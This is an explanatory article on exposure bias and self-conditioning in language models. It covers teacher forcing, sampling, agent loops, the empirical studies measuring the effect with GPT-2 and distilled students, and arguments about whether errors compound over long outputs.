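# Exposure bias and self-conditioning: how language models respond to their own errors in long generations

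## How language models are trained and how they generate text

Exposure bias and self-conditioning are two ways a language model's earlier output can affect what it produces next. Exposure bias is the loss in quality that arises because a model trains on text that others wrote but generates by continuing its own. Self-conditioning is an increase in the chance of a new error when the model's context contains its own earlier errors. Both effects stem from the difference between how a model learns and how it generates text. They matter most for long outputs, and outputs have become very long. A chatbot's answer may run to a page, while a software agent may take hundreds of steps on one task.

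### The probability of a text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, called the prefix, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), the prefix is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary is simplified to four words. The model computes a score for each word, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

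Next-token probabilities are enough to give a probability for a whole text. By the chain rule of probability, a text of tokens $w_1, \dots, w_T$ has the probability

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_{<t}),$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$. The last token has to be a special one that marks the end of the text. Without it, as Ou (2022), in *Energy-Based Models with Applications to Speech and Language Processing*, points out, the probabilities of all texts of any one length would already sum to 1, and those of all texts together would sum to infinity.

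The product is exact. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) note in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that a sufficiently powerful next-token predictor could therefore represent any distribution over texts, including one over carefully planned arguments. In practice, a finite network learns the factors imperfectly from finite data.

### Teacher forcing

Training adjusts the network's parameters, written $\theta$, so as to make the training texts as probable as possible. This is maximum likelihood. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, the quantity to maximise for one text is

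$$\log P_\theta(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(w_t \mid w_{<t}).$$

For each term, the network receives the first $t-1$ tokens of a real text and assigns probabilities to the next one. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. In the four-word example, the loss is about 0.82 if the text continues with "all" and about 2.53 if it continues with "that". The prefix for the next position then includes the real token, whatever token the network would have generated. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice teacher forcing, its usual name.

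The term "teacher forcing" is older than large language models. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied networks whose outputs feed back into them as inputs. They describe replacing a unit's actual output with the "teacher signal" in later computation whenever such a signal exists, in a passage reproduced in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* They treated this as one technique among others, but maximising the sum above requires it, because every term is conditional on the true tokens before it. *Professor Forcing* (2016), a paper on training recurrent networks, can therefore use "maximum likelihood" and "teacher forcing" as two names for the same thing.

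A common analogy is an exam in which each part depends on the previous answer. The teacher marks each answer and then gives the student the correct one to use in the next part, so that one mistake does not spoil the rest. This speeds up learning and is nearly indispensable early in training, because an untrained network produces more or less random tokens and would learn little from a prefix made of them.

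Teacher forcing can also cause another problem, which is easy to confuse with exposure bias. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe a puzzle in which several chains of points lead away from a start and only one reaches the goal. The first step is hard because choosing the right chain requires looking ahead to its end. Every later step is trivial for a network that can see the previous correct point, since only one link leads on from it. Teacher forcing supplies that point, so the network can fit the later steps by simple lookup and has little left from which to learn the first. The network then predicts badly even when every previous token is correct, whereas exposure bias concerns a model that predicts well after correct prefixes but then has to continue from prefixes it generated itself.

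### Generation

To generate text, a program uses the same network in a loop. It draws one token at random according to the network's probabilities, appends the token to the prefix, asks the network for new probabilities given the longer prefix, and repeats until the end token comes up or the text reaches a set length. Jurafsky and Martin trace the idea of sampling text in this way to Claude Shannon's work of 1948. If $x$ is the prompt and a hat marks a token that came from the model, each step is

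$$\hat{w}_t \sim P_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, \hat{w}_{<t}).$$

The only change from the training formula is the hat on the prefix.

Developers can adjust how the next token is drawn. Always taking the most probable token gives generic and often repetitive text. Drawing strictly by the probabilities produces an odd token fairly often, because the vocabulary holds a great many tokens that are each very unlikely but together make up a sizeable share of the probability. The usual compromise is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before applying softmax. In the textbook example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95. A low temperature makes unlikely tokens rare, but it doesn't prevent errors when the network gives the highest probability to a wrong token.

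Whatever the setting, the basic loop never removes or changes a token after sampling it. A model can write a correction later, but the mistake stays in the prefix, and the network computes its next probabilities from both.

### Two distributions over prefixes

A language model predicts the next token from two kinds of prefix. During training, the prefix is the part of a training text that comes before some position. When the model generates text, the prefix is the prompt plus whatever the model has produced so far. Teacher forcing minimises the average loss over the training prefixes, but the output a user gets depends on how the model performs on prefixes that contain its own text.

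Suppose a model is partway through the sentence "The Nile flows north into the Mediterranean." After "The Nile flows", it gives "north" a probability of 0.90 and "south" 0.05. In training, this small error brings almost no penalty, and the model makes its next prediction from "The Nile flows north" regardless. In generation, one run in twenty produces "south", which then stays in the prefix for the rest of the text. Few writers have written "The Nile flows south", so the model has seen few examples of what follows it. It might continue "into the Mediterranean", which is correct but leaves the first error in place. It might continue "into Lake Victoria", which fits "south" but adds a second error. Or it might correct itself by writing "or rather north". Published text contains few such corrections, because writers mostly delete their mistakes before anyone else reads them.

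If a model's probabilities matched those of the training text after every prefix that can occur, sampling from it at a temperature of 1 would reproduce the distribution of the training text exactly. Generated text differs from training text because learning is imperfect and, to some extent, because temperatures other than 1 are used to change the distribution. Small errors in the model's probabilities after familiar prefixes lead it to unfamiliar ones. The training sum has no term for a prefix that never occurs in the training data, so the model's behaviour there depends on how well it generalises.

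Statisticians use the term covariate shift for a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. For a language model, it follows mathematically that the two distributions differ, but how much harm this does is an empirical question, and researchers dispute the size of the effect. The model may generalise well despite the difference.

### Three stages of training

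Developers today train a model in three stages, and the stages differ in whose prefixes they use.

In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. This is teacher forcing, as described above, with prefixes written by people rather than generated by the network.

The next stage, supervised fine-tuning, uses demonstrations, each of which pairs a prompt with a good response. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap in LLMs by Leveraging Self-Generated Tokens* (Cen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the objective as the same sum of log-probabilities, now over the tokens of the response given the prompt. When the model learns to produce the tenth token of a response, its input includes the demonstrator's first nine. Developers often take demonstrations from a stronger model instead of a person, but the prefixes still don't come from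 the model being trained.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes whole responses and a scorer rates them. For conversation, the scorer is often a second network that approximates human preferences; for programming, it can be a set of tests run on the code. Training then makes the tokens of better responses more probable and those of worse ones less probable. Every prefix in this stage is text the model produced, including its mistakes. The exception is preference training on a fixed set of paired answers, one marked as better than the other, because the model being trained may not have written them.

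Ou's statement that a model trained with teacher forcing never encounters its own errors during training applies to the first two stages. It also applied to the entire training of most text generators when researchers first raised the issue. A model trained with reinforcement learning has encountered its own errors, at least on the kinds of task its developers chose for that stage. The feedback it gets is coarse, however. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) point out that the kind of reinforcement learning they tested typically gives one score for an entire attempt, without identifying which of its many steps went wrong.

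### The agent loop

Much current use of language models involves more than writing a single text from a single prompt. An agent is a program that connects a language model to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and lets it work on a task over many steps. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's software agent. The program assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the tools and the user's request. The model responds with some reasoning and then either a final message or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the reasoning, the request and the tool's output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another request. In Bolin's example, a user wants an architecture diagram in a project's README file.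 The model reasons briefly and requests the command that prints the file, and the file's contents become part of the next prompt.

Li and colleagues put the loop into notation. Let $x$ be the initial prompt, $a_t$ the model's action at step $t$ (its reasoning together with its use of a tool) and $o_t$ the observation, meaning the text that the environment returns. Write $s_t$ for the history before step $t$: the prompt, followed by every earlier action and its observation in order. Then

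$$a_t \sim \pi(\,\cdot \mid s_t), \qquad o_t \sim \mathrm{Env}(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here the policy $\pi$ is the language model, which still writes each action token by token as described above. The trajectory is the full record $(x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$. The model's context is everything it can read when it produces its next output. In the basic loop, the context at step $t$ is the whole trajectory up to that point.

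The context thus grows with every step, while the earlier text stays unchanged. In Codex, the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. Bolin explains that this saves computation, because the servers can reuse earlier work only where the beginning of the prompt is unchanged. Even when a user changes a setting partway through, Codex is designed to append a note about the change rather than edit the earlier message. As a side effect, mistaken reasoning and failed commands also stay in the context.

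A language model can process only a limited number of tokens at once, a limit known as its context window. The coding agent Codex keeps the conversation history until it passes a set threshold, then replaces it with a shorter version. In an early form of this "compaction", the model wrote a summary, which became the input for everything after it. An error in the summary would have remained in the model's input even after the original history was removed.

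An agent's context can include role labels that a bare prefix lacks. Each item in Codex's input has a role, such as "user" or "assistant", which indicates how much weight its content should have, and the model's own earlier messages have the lowest-priority role. A model could use these labels to treat its own past statements with caution, but it may not do so.

The observations come from outside the model, but many of them depend on what it did earlier. If an agent misspells a function name while editing a file, it can encounter the misspelling several steps later in the file's contents or in an error message from a test. Formally, $o_t$ depends on all the actions up to step $t$. The initial prompt stays the same length as actions and observations are added after it, so in a long run it becomes a small part of the context. This raises the question of how a model's work changes when most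 of what it reads is text that it wrote or caused.

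## Exposure bias: what it means and how large it is

The worry about self-written prefixes took its present form in 2015, in a paper by Samy Bengio and colleagues on a training method called scheduled sampling and in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* by Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues. In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) credit Ranzato's group with defining exposure bias, as a mismatch between maximum-likelihood training and generation. Ranzato's group also suggested that the mismatch might make errors accumulate as a text grows. To reduce the mismatch, scheduled sampling puts some of the model's own predictions into the training prefixes, and Ranzato's method, MIXER, moves from teacher forcing towards reinforcement learning.

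By 2019, researchers had proposed about a dozen more remedies, but few had measured the problem these were meant to solve. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019, later revised), He, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that teacher forcing was still the standard way to train language models, and that several alternatives produced worse text. They split the usual claim into two parts that can be true or false separately. The first is that a model writes worse after its own prefixes than after real ones, and the second is that the damage grows with the length of the text.

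### An exact definition

Writers use "exposure bias" both for the mismatch between training prefixes and generated ones and for the harm that mismatch does. *Generalization in Generation* (Schmidt, 2019) treats exposure bias as a symptom and teacher forcing as its cause, if it has one. Reserving the term for the harm is more useful, because every imperfect model has the mismatch.

To put a number on it, let $\ell(h)$ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities after a prefix $h$ and the correct ones. Let $d_{\text{ref}}$ be the distribution of prefixes in reference texts, and $d_\theta$ the distribution of prefixes that the model generates. Exposure bias is the difference between two averages:

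$$\mathrm{EB} = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_\theta}[\ell(h)] - \mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_{\text{ref}}}[\ell(h)].$$

*The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for a small model that learns from a larger one. The subtraction is essential because a poor model has a large $\ell$ after any prefix. Only the part of its error that disappears when it continues from a reference prefix counts as exposure bias.

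The difficulty is defining "the correct ones". A large body of text shows what people write after "The Nile flows", but no such record exists for a garbled prefix that nobody ever wrote, and it isn't obvious what a correct continuation would be. Researchers either score the continuation itself, with human raters or automatic measures, or use another model as the source of correct text, and their choice affects the result.

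### What a perfect model would do

Teacher forcing alone doesn't produce exposure bias. A model with the right probabilities after every prefix would reproduce the distribution of the reference text, so its own prefixes would have the same distribution as real ones. Its exposure bias would then be zero, even if it had never trained on its own output.

Rewriting the definition shows what else it takes:

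$$\mathrm{EB} = \sum_h \big(d_\theta(h) - d_{\text{ref}}(h)\big)\,\ell(h).$$

The sum is zero if the model generates each prefix exactly as often as the reference texts contain it. For prefixes of a given length, it is also zero if the error is the same after all of them, because the differences in the brackets then cancel. So exposure bias requires both that model error shifts the prefixes and that the error is larger after the prefixes the model over-produces. He and colleagues mention an extreme case of insensitivity to prefixes, a model that ignores the preceding words when it picks each word. Its output is equally bad after any prefix, so it easily passes their test for exposure bias.

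They also construct a case with a large effect. Texts have two tokens, each A or B, and all four combinations are equally common. The model starts with A 90% of the time. After A, it gives another A a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.5, and after B its probabilities are correct. One probability printed in the paper doesn't fit its results, but these values do. If $\ell$ is the total variation distance, which here equals the error in the probability of A, it is 0.4 after A and 0 after B. Its average is 0.2 over real prefixes and 0.36 over the model's own, so the exposure bias is 0.16 as a difference or 1.8 as a ratio.

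He and colleagues doubt that training would ever produce such a model. If it predicts better after B, the training data probably contained more texts that begin with B, and training should then also have made the model start with B more often. A model therefore tends to be accurate after the prefixes it generates most often. The argument works well for two tokens, but over a hundred tokens almost every prefix is new, whether a person or a model wrote it, and accuracy depends on how the model generalises rather than on how often it has seen that prefix.

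Their other objection is to the word "bias". With unlimited data, maximum likelihood amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data distribution to the model's distribution over whole texts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{data}} \,\|\, P_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P_{\text{data}}}\left[\log \frac{P_{\text{data}}(w)}{P_\theta(w)}\right].$$

The model samples from that same distribution $P_\theta$, so the training objective already concerns generation, but unevenly, because it averages only over real texts. If a model put 5% of its probability on nonsense and otherwise matched the data, its divergence would be $-\log 0.95$, or about 0.05 for an entire text, while the single word "all" in the textbook example added 0.82. Yet one in twenty of the model's texts would be nonsense. The objective has the right minimum, but it only weakly penalizes some departures from it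 that readers would notice at once.

The thought experiment also assumes plain sampling at a temperature of 1. Any other setting brings a mismatch back, even for a perfect model. If the most probable token has a probability of 0.6 at every step, a program that always picks it will write a 100-token text that real writers would produce less than once in $10^{22}$ attempts. A perfect model would still give the right probabilities after such a prefix, so the mismatch comes from the sampling rule, not the model. But an ordinary model has seen few such prefixes and may make large errors after them. Truncation, which discards improbable tokens before each draw, also changes the prefixes, but it can reduce the errors in them. He et al. left it out of their main experiments because it might have hidden the effect they wanted to measure.

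### Is it only a failure to generalise?

Schmidt argues that exposure bias is a lack of generalisation with respect to some measure other than likelihood, usually one that nobody has specified, and not a defect of the training method. Maximum likelihood requires the true tokens in the prefixes, and a network with enough capacity could match the training distribution that way.

Likelihood on held-out text measures only the probability a model assigns to the sentences in the test set. Probability assigned to a sensible new sentence therefore lowers the score as much as the same probability assigned to a malformed one. People who complain of exposure bias care whether a new sentence is sensible or malformed, and Schmidt suggests that they state this preference as an explicit objective. On this view, training on altered prefixes helps because it acts as regularisation, which means it stops the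 network from fitting its training data too closely.

Schmidt's experiments are consistent with this. He trained recurrent networks on most of one million sentences from books and tested them on the rest. A plain language model reached an average loss of 47.65 per sentence in training and 53.01 on the held-out sentences. Replacing the true word in the prefix with the model's own prediction 1% of the time raised the training loss to 48.08 and lowered the held-out loss to 52.90. Fitting the training data slightly worse and new data slightly better is the usual sign of regularisation. The experiment can't show that exposure bias fell, though, because the held-out loss also uses only real prefixes. Schmidt complains that nobody had managed to separate exposure bias from held-out likelihood in general.

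His proposition holds if "generalisation" covers every kind of unfamiliar input. The word ordinarily refers to the step from training texts to new texts of the same kind. Exposure bias concerns one particular shift in the input, which the model itself causes, and it can exist without any failure to generalise in the ordinary sense. For example, a network that is too small for its task could be trained on an endless supply of text, never seeing the same passage twice. Its loss would then be the same on training text and new text. It would still make errors, those errors would still change its prefixes, and it might predict worse as a result. He and colleagues therefore reject an earlier attempt to measure exposure bias by comparing seen with unseen data.

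### Label bias and long contexts

Label bias is a related problem, which Ou covers alongside exposure bias. In one of his examples, the training set is three sentences: "Tom likes tea", "John likes tea" and "Alice like tea". A model that looks only at the previous word learns to give "tea" nearly all the probability after "likes", and just as much after "like". Because the probabilities must sum to 1 at every step, the wrong verb doesn't lower the probability of what follows. The problem comes from normalising at each step, and training on different prefixes wouldn't change that. Some researchers have therefore tried models that score a whole text and normalise only once.

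Length alone can also worsen predictions, so a model may do worse after 50,000 tokens of correct human-written text than after 500. Comparing early and late parts of a generated text therefore mixes this decline with exposure bias. The definition above avoids this problem as long as the reference and self-written prefixes are equally long.

### Self-recovery in a small Wikipedia model

The first direct measurements of exposure bias used models that are tiny by today's standards. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but the methods are still in use.

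He and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer on about 50 million words of Wikipedia. Its perplexity on unseen articles was about 28, which is roughly the uncertainty of a choice among 28 equally likely words. They then gave it four kinds of prefix: real text, text it had generated itself, real text with the words shuffled, and words drawn at random from the vocabulary. They saw no noticeable difference in quality between the continuations of real and self-generated prefixes. In one example, they shuffled the opening of an article about Frank Headlam, an Australian air force officer, and the model soon returned to readable sentences about wing commanders and squadrons. Even after random words, its output had some grammatical structure. They called this ability self-recovery. If errors always led to more errors, the text after a shuffled prefix should have kept getting worse.

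To quantify the comparison, they let the model write 20 words after each prefix and scored the results with standard automatic measures. One of these, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that a text shares with real text. Their first metric is

$$\text{EB-M}(l) = \frac{\text{score after real prefixes of length } l}{\text{score after the model's own prefixes of length } l},$$

so that a value of 1.01 means that real prefixes raise the score by 1%. For prefixes of 20 to 60 words, the ratio for BLEU lay between 0.998 and 1.003, and no other measure gave more than 1.008. Shuffled prefixes gave 1.06 to 1.10. When the researchers replaced 30% of the words in a real prefix with random ones, quality fell by about 10%. They also let the model write for a while after a shuffled prefix before they began scoring. The longer it wrote, the smaller the penalty became.

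This metric has a weakness that the paper acknowledges. Even after a real prefix, the model writes the 20 scored words from its own output, so some exposure bias remains in the numerator. A second metric, EB-C, looks at a single next-token prediction:

$$\text{EB-C}(l) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_\theta}[\ell(h)]}{\mathbb{E}_{h \sim d_{\text{ref}}}[\ell(h)]}, \qquad |h| = l.$$

This measure is the ratio form of the definition above, and it requires the correct probabilities after every prefix. To get these, the researchers treated a trained 16-layer model as the source of all real text and trained a 4-layer model on its samples. Most values were 1.01 or 1.02, and they didn't rise with length. Shuffled prefixes gave almost 1.9.

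Human raters agreed. A pool of 130 crowd workers scored continuations from 0 to 5, and those after real prefixes scored 0.02 to 0.04 points higher for quality. They scored 0.11 to 0.13 points higher, or about 3%, for consistency with the preceding text. Part of the consistency gap reflects the prefixes themselves, since being consistent with a worse text is harder.

In the same test, a model called ScratchGAN, trained without teacher forcing, had EB-C values mostly below 1, meaning that it mostly predicted better after its own prefixes than after real ones. This is good evidence that the metric responds to the training method. A low value indicates little about quality, however, because ScratchGAN's text was worse than an ordinary model's.

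These results are strong evidence against the idea that a model's grammar and style break down within a hundred words. They are much weaker evidence about factual errors. After the real Headlam prefix, the model described a squadron recently withdrawn from service in France, in a passage set in 1942. Such a sentence lowers BLEU only slightly, and a rater who judges whether a text is grammatical, informative and logical may not notice it. "Recovery" here means a return to fluent text on roughly the same subject. A model that has written "The Nile flows south" can recover in this sense without correcting the claim.

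### Accumulation in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using ideas from imitation learning, in which a learner copies an expert's decisions. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the learner to reproduce the expert's choices in situations the expert encountered. Teacher forcing is the same procedure, with tokens as the decisions and prefixes as the situations. In theory, once the learner acts alone, its total error can grow anywhere from linearly to quadratically with length.

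For the distance $\ell(h)$ they take the KL divergence of the model's next-token distribution from that of an oracle, meaning a source of correct probabilities. Let $R(l)$ be the model's total error over the first $l$ tokens when it continues from its own text, and $E(l)$ the total over equally long stretches of reference text. The excess accumulated error is

$$\%\mathrm{ExAccErr}(l) = \frac{R(l) - E(l)}{E(l)} \times 100.$$

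It is 0% if the model's own prefixes do no harm, and 100% if they double its total error.

The model they tested was the smallest GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with 117 million parameters. A copy of GPT-2 with further training on Wikipedia articles served as the oracle. From each of 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens, the model wrote on to a maximum length of 512. Total error grew almost with the square of the length, and the excess percentage rose almost in a straight line. The size of the excess depended heavily on how the program chose each token:

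| Method of choosing tokens | Excess accumulated error | Repetition of four-token sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable (greedy) | 61% | 0.90 |
| Beam search with 5 candidates | 70% | 0.81 |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling, temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 |
| Sampling from the top 100 tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
| Sampling from the top 94% of probability | 49% | 0.22 |

Beam search tracks several partial texts at once and returns the most probable one it finds. Human text has a repetition score of 0.03. For greedy decoding, the paper reports an excess of 61% in its results table but over 70% in a graph caption.

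Arora and colleagues infer that accumulated error probably explains why GPT-2 falls into loops under greedy decoding, when it always takes the most probable token. In one of their examples, it repeatedly wrote the same sentence about the breaking of a blockade. The link is plausible, but looping could also cause the higher error, since a text that has begun to loop is an unusual prefix and would raise the measured error by itself. Beam search also has more excess error than greedy decoding but less repetition, so the two measures don't match perfectly.

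Greedy decoding and beam search would create unusual prefixes even with a perfect model, so their figures in the table reflect both imperfect training and the decoding rule. Plain sampling at a temperature of 1 comes closest to measuring exposure bias in the strict sense, and its excess error is 39%. A higher temperature lowers the figure, which is odd because it makes unlikely tokens more common. The paper conjectures that some randomness keeps the model away from the most predictable continuations, which lead to loops. The sample at temperature 1.2 doesn't loop, but it describes General Grant under arrest at a "Battle of Camp Amish", so text with a lower excess error can still be false.

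They also found a correlation of 0.9997 between perplexity and the average error per step on reference prefixes, but only 0.40 between perplexity and the error per step on the model's own prefixes. A developer who tracks only perplexity in routine testing can therefore miss the problem, because perplexity measures how well a model continues other people's text.

### Why the two results differ

The effect was 1–3% in one study and 39% in the other for the same kind of sampling. Several differences between the experiments could explain this gap.

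The most obvious difference between the two studies is length. He and colleagues mostly used prefixes of up to 60 tokens, with some checks at 80 and 100, while Arora and colleagues let the model write about 460. If the excess rose linearly to 39% at the end, it would have been about 5% over the first 60 tokens. That is much closer to the earlier result, although He and colleagues saw no upward trend within their range.

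The choice of distance also matters. He et al. used measures with an upper limit, such as total variation, which can't exceed 1. KL divergence has no limit, so its total can be dominated by a few positions where the model gives almost no probability to a token that the oracle favours. Rare but severe failures would then greatly raise the result of the study that used KL but barely change He et al.'s.

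Both results also depend on their baselines, which differ. In the EB-C experiment, the small model was far from its reference even after real prefixes, with a perplexity of 84 on Wikipedia against 24. When the baseline error is already that large, extra error after self-written prefixes changes the ratio little. GPT-2 started much closer to its oracle, a version of GPT-2 specialised in Wikipedia. However, GPT-2 itself had been trained on general web pages. A Wikipedia prompt gives both models information about the kind of text to produce, but that information has less influence as GPT-2 continues in its own style. The two models' predictions may then diverge because of style, so some of the 39% could come from the difference between domains.

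The average effect appears to have been small over a few dozen tokens and clearly larger over several hundred. Neither experiment establishes how large it is for long texts, because the result depends on the distance used and on what stands in for correct text.

### Hallucination in translation

*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) suggests that averages on familiar material may hide the most important cases of exposure bias. Hallucinations, which are fluent translations with little connection to the source sentence, become common under domain shift, for instance when a system trained on one type of document translates another. In experiments on three datasets, each with several test domains, Wang and Sennrich found that exposure bias was partly responsible for these hallucinations. Minimum Risk Training, which trains a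 system on translations it has produced itself, reduced them. Wang and Sennrich also connect exposure bias with a long-standing puzzle in translation, which is that a wider beam search finds more probable translations but makes quality worse.

Schmidt notes that a translation system depends less on its own previous words than a free text generator does, because it can also use the source sentence. This may explain why exposure bias is worse in unfamiliar domains. If the system gets less information from an unfamiliar kind of source, it relies more on what it has already written, and an early mistake has more influence on the rest of the translation.

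The evidence for a causal link is indirect. Minimum Risk Training changes the source of the prefixes, but it also replaces the token-by-token loss with a score for the whole sentence, and either change could reduce hallucination. Arora and colleagues object that neither this study nor Schmidt's directly links the failure on unfamiliar data to exposure bias. Their objection does not refute Wang and Sennrich's practical conclusion that methods against exposure bias can be worthwhile even if they bring no gain on familiar test sets, because they make a system more robust on unfamiliar ones.

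### Measurements against a teacher model

More recent measurements come from work on distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher". The teacher can serve as the missing reference because it gives next-token probabilities after any prefix, even one that no person would write. It is also a suitable reference because the student is trained to imitate it.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Next-Token Alignment*, studied students with up to about 2 billion parameters that answer questions about images, with teachers of 7 to 8 billion. They set aside 1,000 examples with answers of more than 100 tokens and added up the KL divergence between teacher and student along the answer. They did this once with the reference answer as the prefix and once with the student's own:

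$$E_{\text{train}}(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \text{data}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T \,\|\, P_S)(h_t)\big], \qquad E_{\text{test}}(l) = \sum_{t=1}^{l} \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim P_S}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_T \,\|\, P_S)(h_t)\big].$$

Here $P_T$ is the teacher, $P_S$ is the student, and $h_t$ is the prefix before token $t$. The gap between the two totals widened steadily as answers got longer.

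Chen and colleagues also computed the excess accumulated error, this time with text written by the teacher as the baseline. For students trained by ordinary fine-tuning or ordinary distillation, the excess rose quickly and then levelled off at about 30%. If the percentage is steady, each additional token adds about 30% more error than it would after a teacher-written prefix, and the absolute gap widens only because there are more tokens to add up. In the GPT-2 result, the percentage itself kept rising. With Chen and colleagues' own training method, which exposes the student to some of its own tokens, the excess stayed between -10% and 10%.

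A student model can learn from its teacher's full list of next-token probabilities (soft labels) or from only one token drawn from it (hard labels). Soft labels contain more information, but Wang and colleagues found that a mixture of both produced better students, and they came upon exposure bias while trying to explain why. On four reasoning benchmarks, a student with 3 billion parameters averaged 51.9% with soft labels and 53.6% with a fixed mixture. The mixture made the student slightly worse at imitating its teacher on the teacher's own text but better at it after the student's own prefixes, where its exposure bias had fallen by more than its fit had deteriorated.

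Here, exposure bias and generalisation error on new text of the usual kind moved in opposite directions, which bears directly on Schmidt's argument. If they were the same thing, a change in training should move both in the same direction. They are therefore separate quantities, and it makes sense to measure them separately.

To obtain exact values, Wang and colleagues built artificial dialogue, mathematics and code tasks with a vocabulary of 64 tokens. A script acted as the teacher, so they knew the correct probabilities after every prefix. Small two-layer networks trained on these tasks had the following exposure bias, in the difference form defined above:

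| Task | Hard labels | Soft labels | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 0.064 | 0.175 | 0.047 |
| Mathematics | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.026 |
| Code | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.028 |

They also traced the effect to individual tokens. At each position they forced one particular token, let the teacher write the rest, and recorded how much the student's later error rose. Most tokens made almost no difference. The large effects came from tokens that determine the meaning of a text, such as the recipient of a message, an operator in a formula or the value that a function returns. They call these positions "bridges", because the next token has to be exactly right, and they call positions with many acceptable continuations "gardens". Soft labels leave a little probability on wrong tokens at the bridges, whereas hard labels concentrate it on the teacher's choice, which makes a harmful error less likely.

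The artificial tasks exaggerate the contrast somewhat, because the script strongly favours one option at each decisive position. Still, the finding makes the definition's requirement of "sensitivity to prefixes" more concrete. It may also explain why average scores over ordinary prose can be so low, since most tokens there are harmless, while a program or a proof has many that are not.

All of these recent figures are for student models with at most 3 billion parameters. The largest models are harder to assess this way because the method needs a better model as the reference, and for the best model there isn't one. Where answers can be checked, task results can serve as the reference instead, but they measure whether a model succeeds, not how far its probabilities have drifted.

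## Whether errors multiply as an output grows longer

A question related to exposure bias is how errors add up, and whether a model that is right at almost every step can still be right at the end of a long output. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued in 2023 that it can't. On a lecture slide, LeCun (2024) draws all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability $e$ of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

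$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If each token independently has a 1% chance of being an error, the chance of an error-free output is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.004% for 1,000. Training can lower this error rate, but LeCun describes the decline on his slide as "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He still held this view in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

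By then, models often wrote correct answers of several thousand tokens. The formula gives a 10,000-token answer a 50% chance of being correct only if $e$ is about 1 in 14,000, so either models make errors that rarely or the formula leaves something out.

### Independence, constant rates and repair

The formula holds if errors are independent, every token has the same risk of error, and the model never repairs an error. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and treats whether these assumptions hold as the empirical question.

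LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, as Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports. An exact version of the formula doesn't need it. Let the hazard $h_t$ be the probability of an error at step $t$, given that every earlier step was correct. Then

$$P(\text{no error in } n \text{ steps}) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} (1-h_t).$$

The probability that a text contains no errors declines exponentially with length if the hazard, the chance that the next token is wrong given no earlier errors, is constant. It declines more slowly if the hazard falls and faster if it rises. Independence between errors matters when estimating the hazard from the average error rate. For example, if 1% of tokens are wrong but wrong tokens come in runs of ten, a new run starts about once in 1,000 tokens. About 90% of 100-token texts then contain no error, compared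 with 37% if errors are independent.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that errors cluster. After a mistake at an important point, a model tends to write fluent text that agrees with it. For a given average error rate, clustering leaves more texts free of errors but puts more errors in the flawed ones.

How errors accumulate may also depend on the type of text. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, derives an upper bound on accumulated error for text in which each part depends mainly on nearby parts, and a lower bound for text in which distant parts depend on each other. Majumdar puts code in the first group, which seems doubtful for long programs, where a function may rely on a definition thousands of lines away.

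Arbuzov and colleagues' main objection is to the constant rate. They divide an output into $k$ key tokens, such as factual claims and logical operators, and $n-k$ others that grammar and the preceding text largely determine:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

In one measurement, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. If each of these key tokens independently has a 1% chance of being wrong and the other tokens are always right, a 1,000-token text with 90 key tokens has a 40% chance of being entirely correct, compared with 0.004% if every token had a 1% chance of being wrong.

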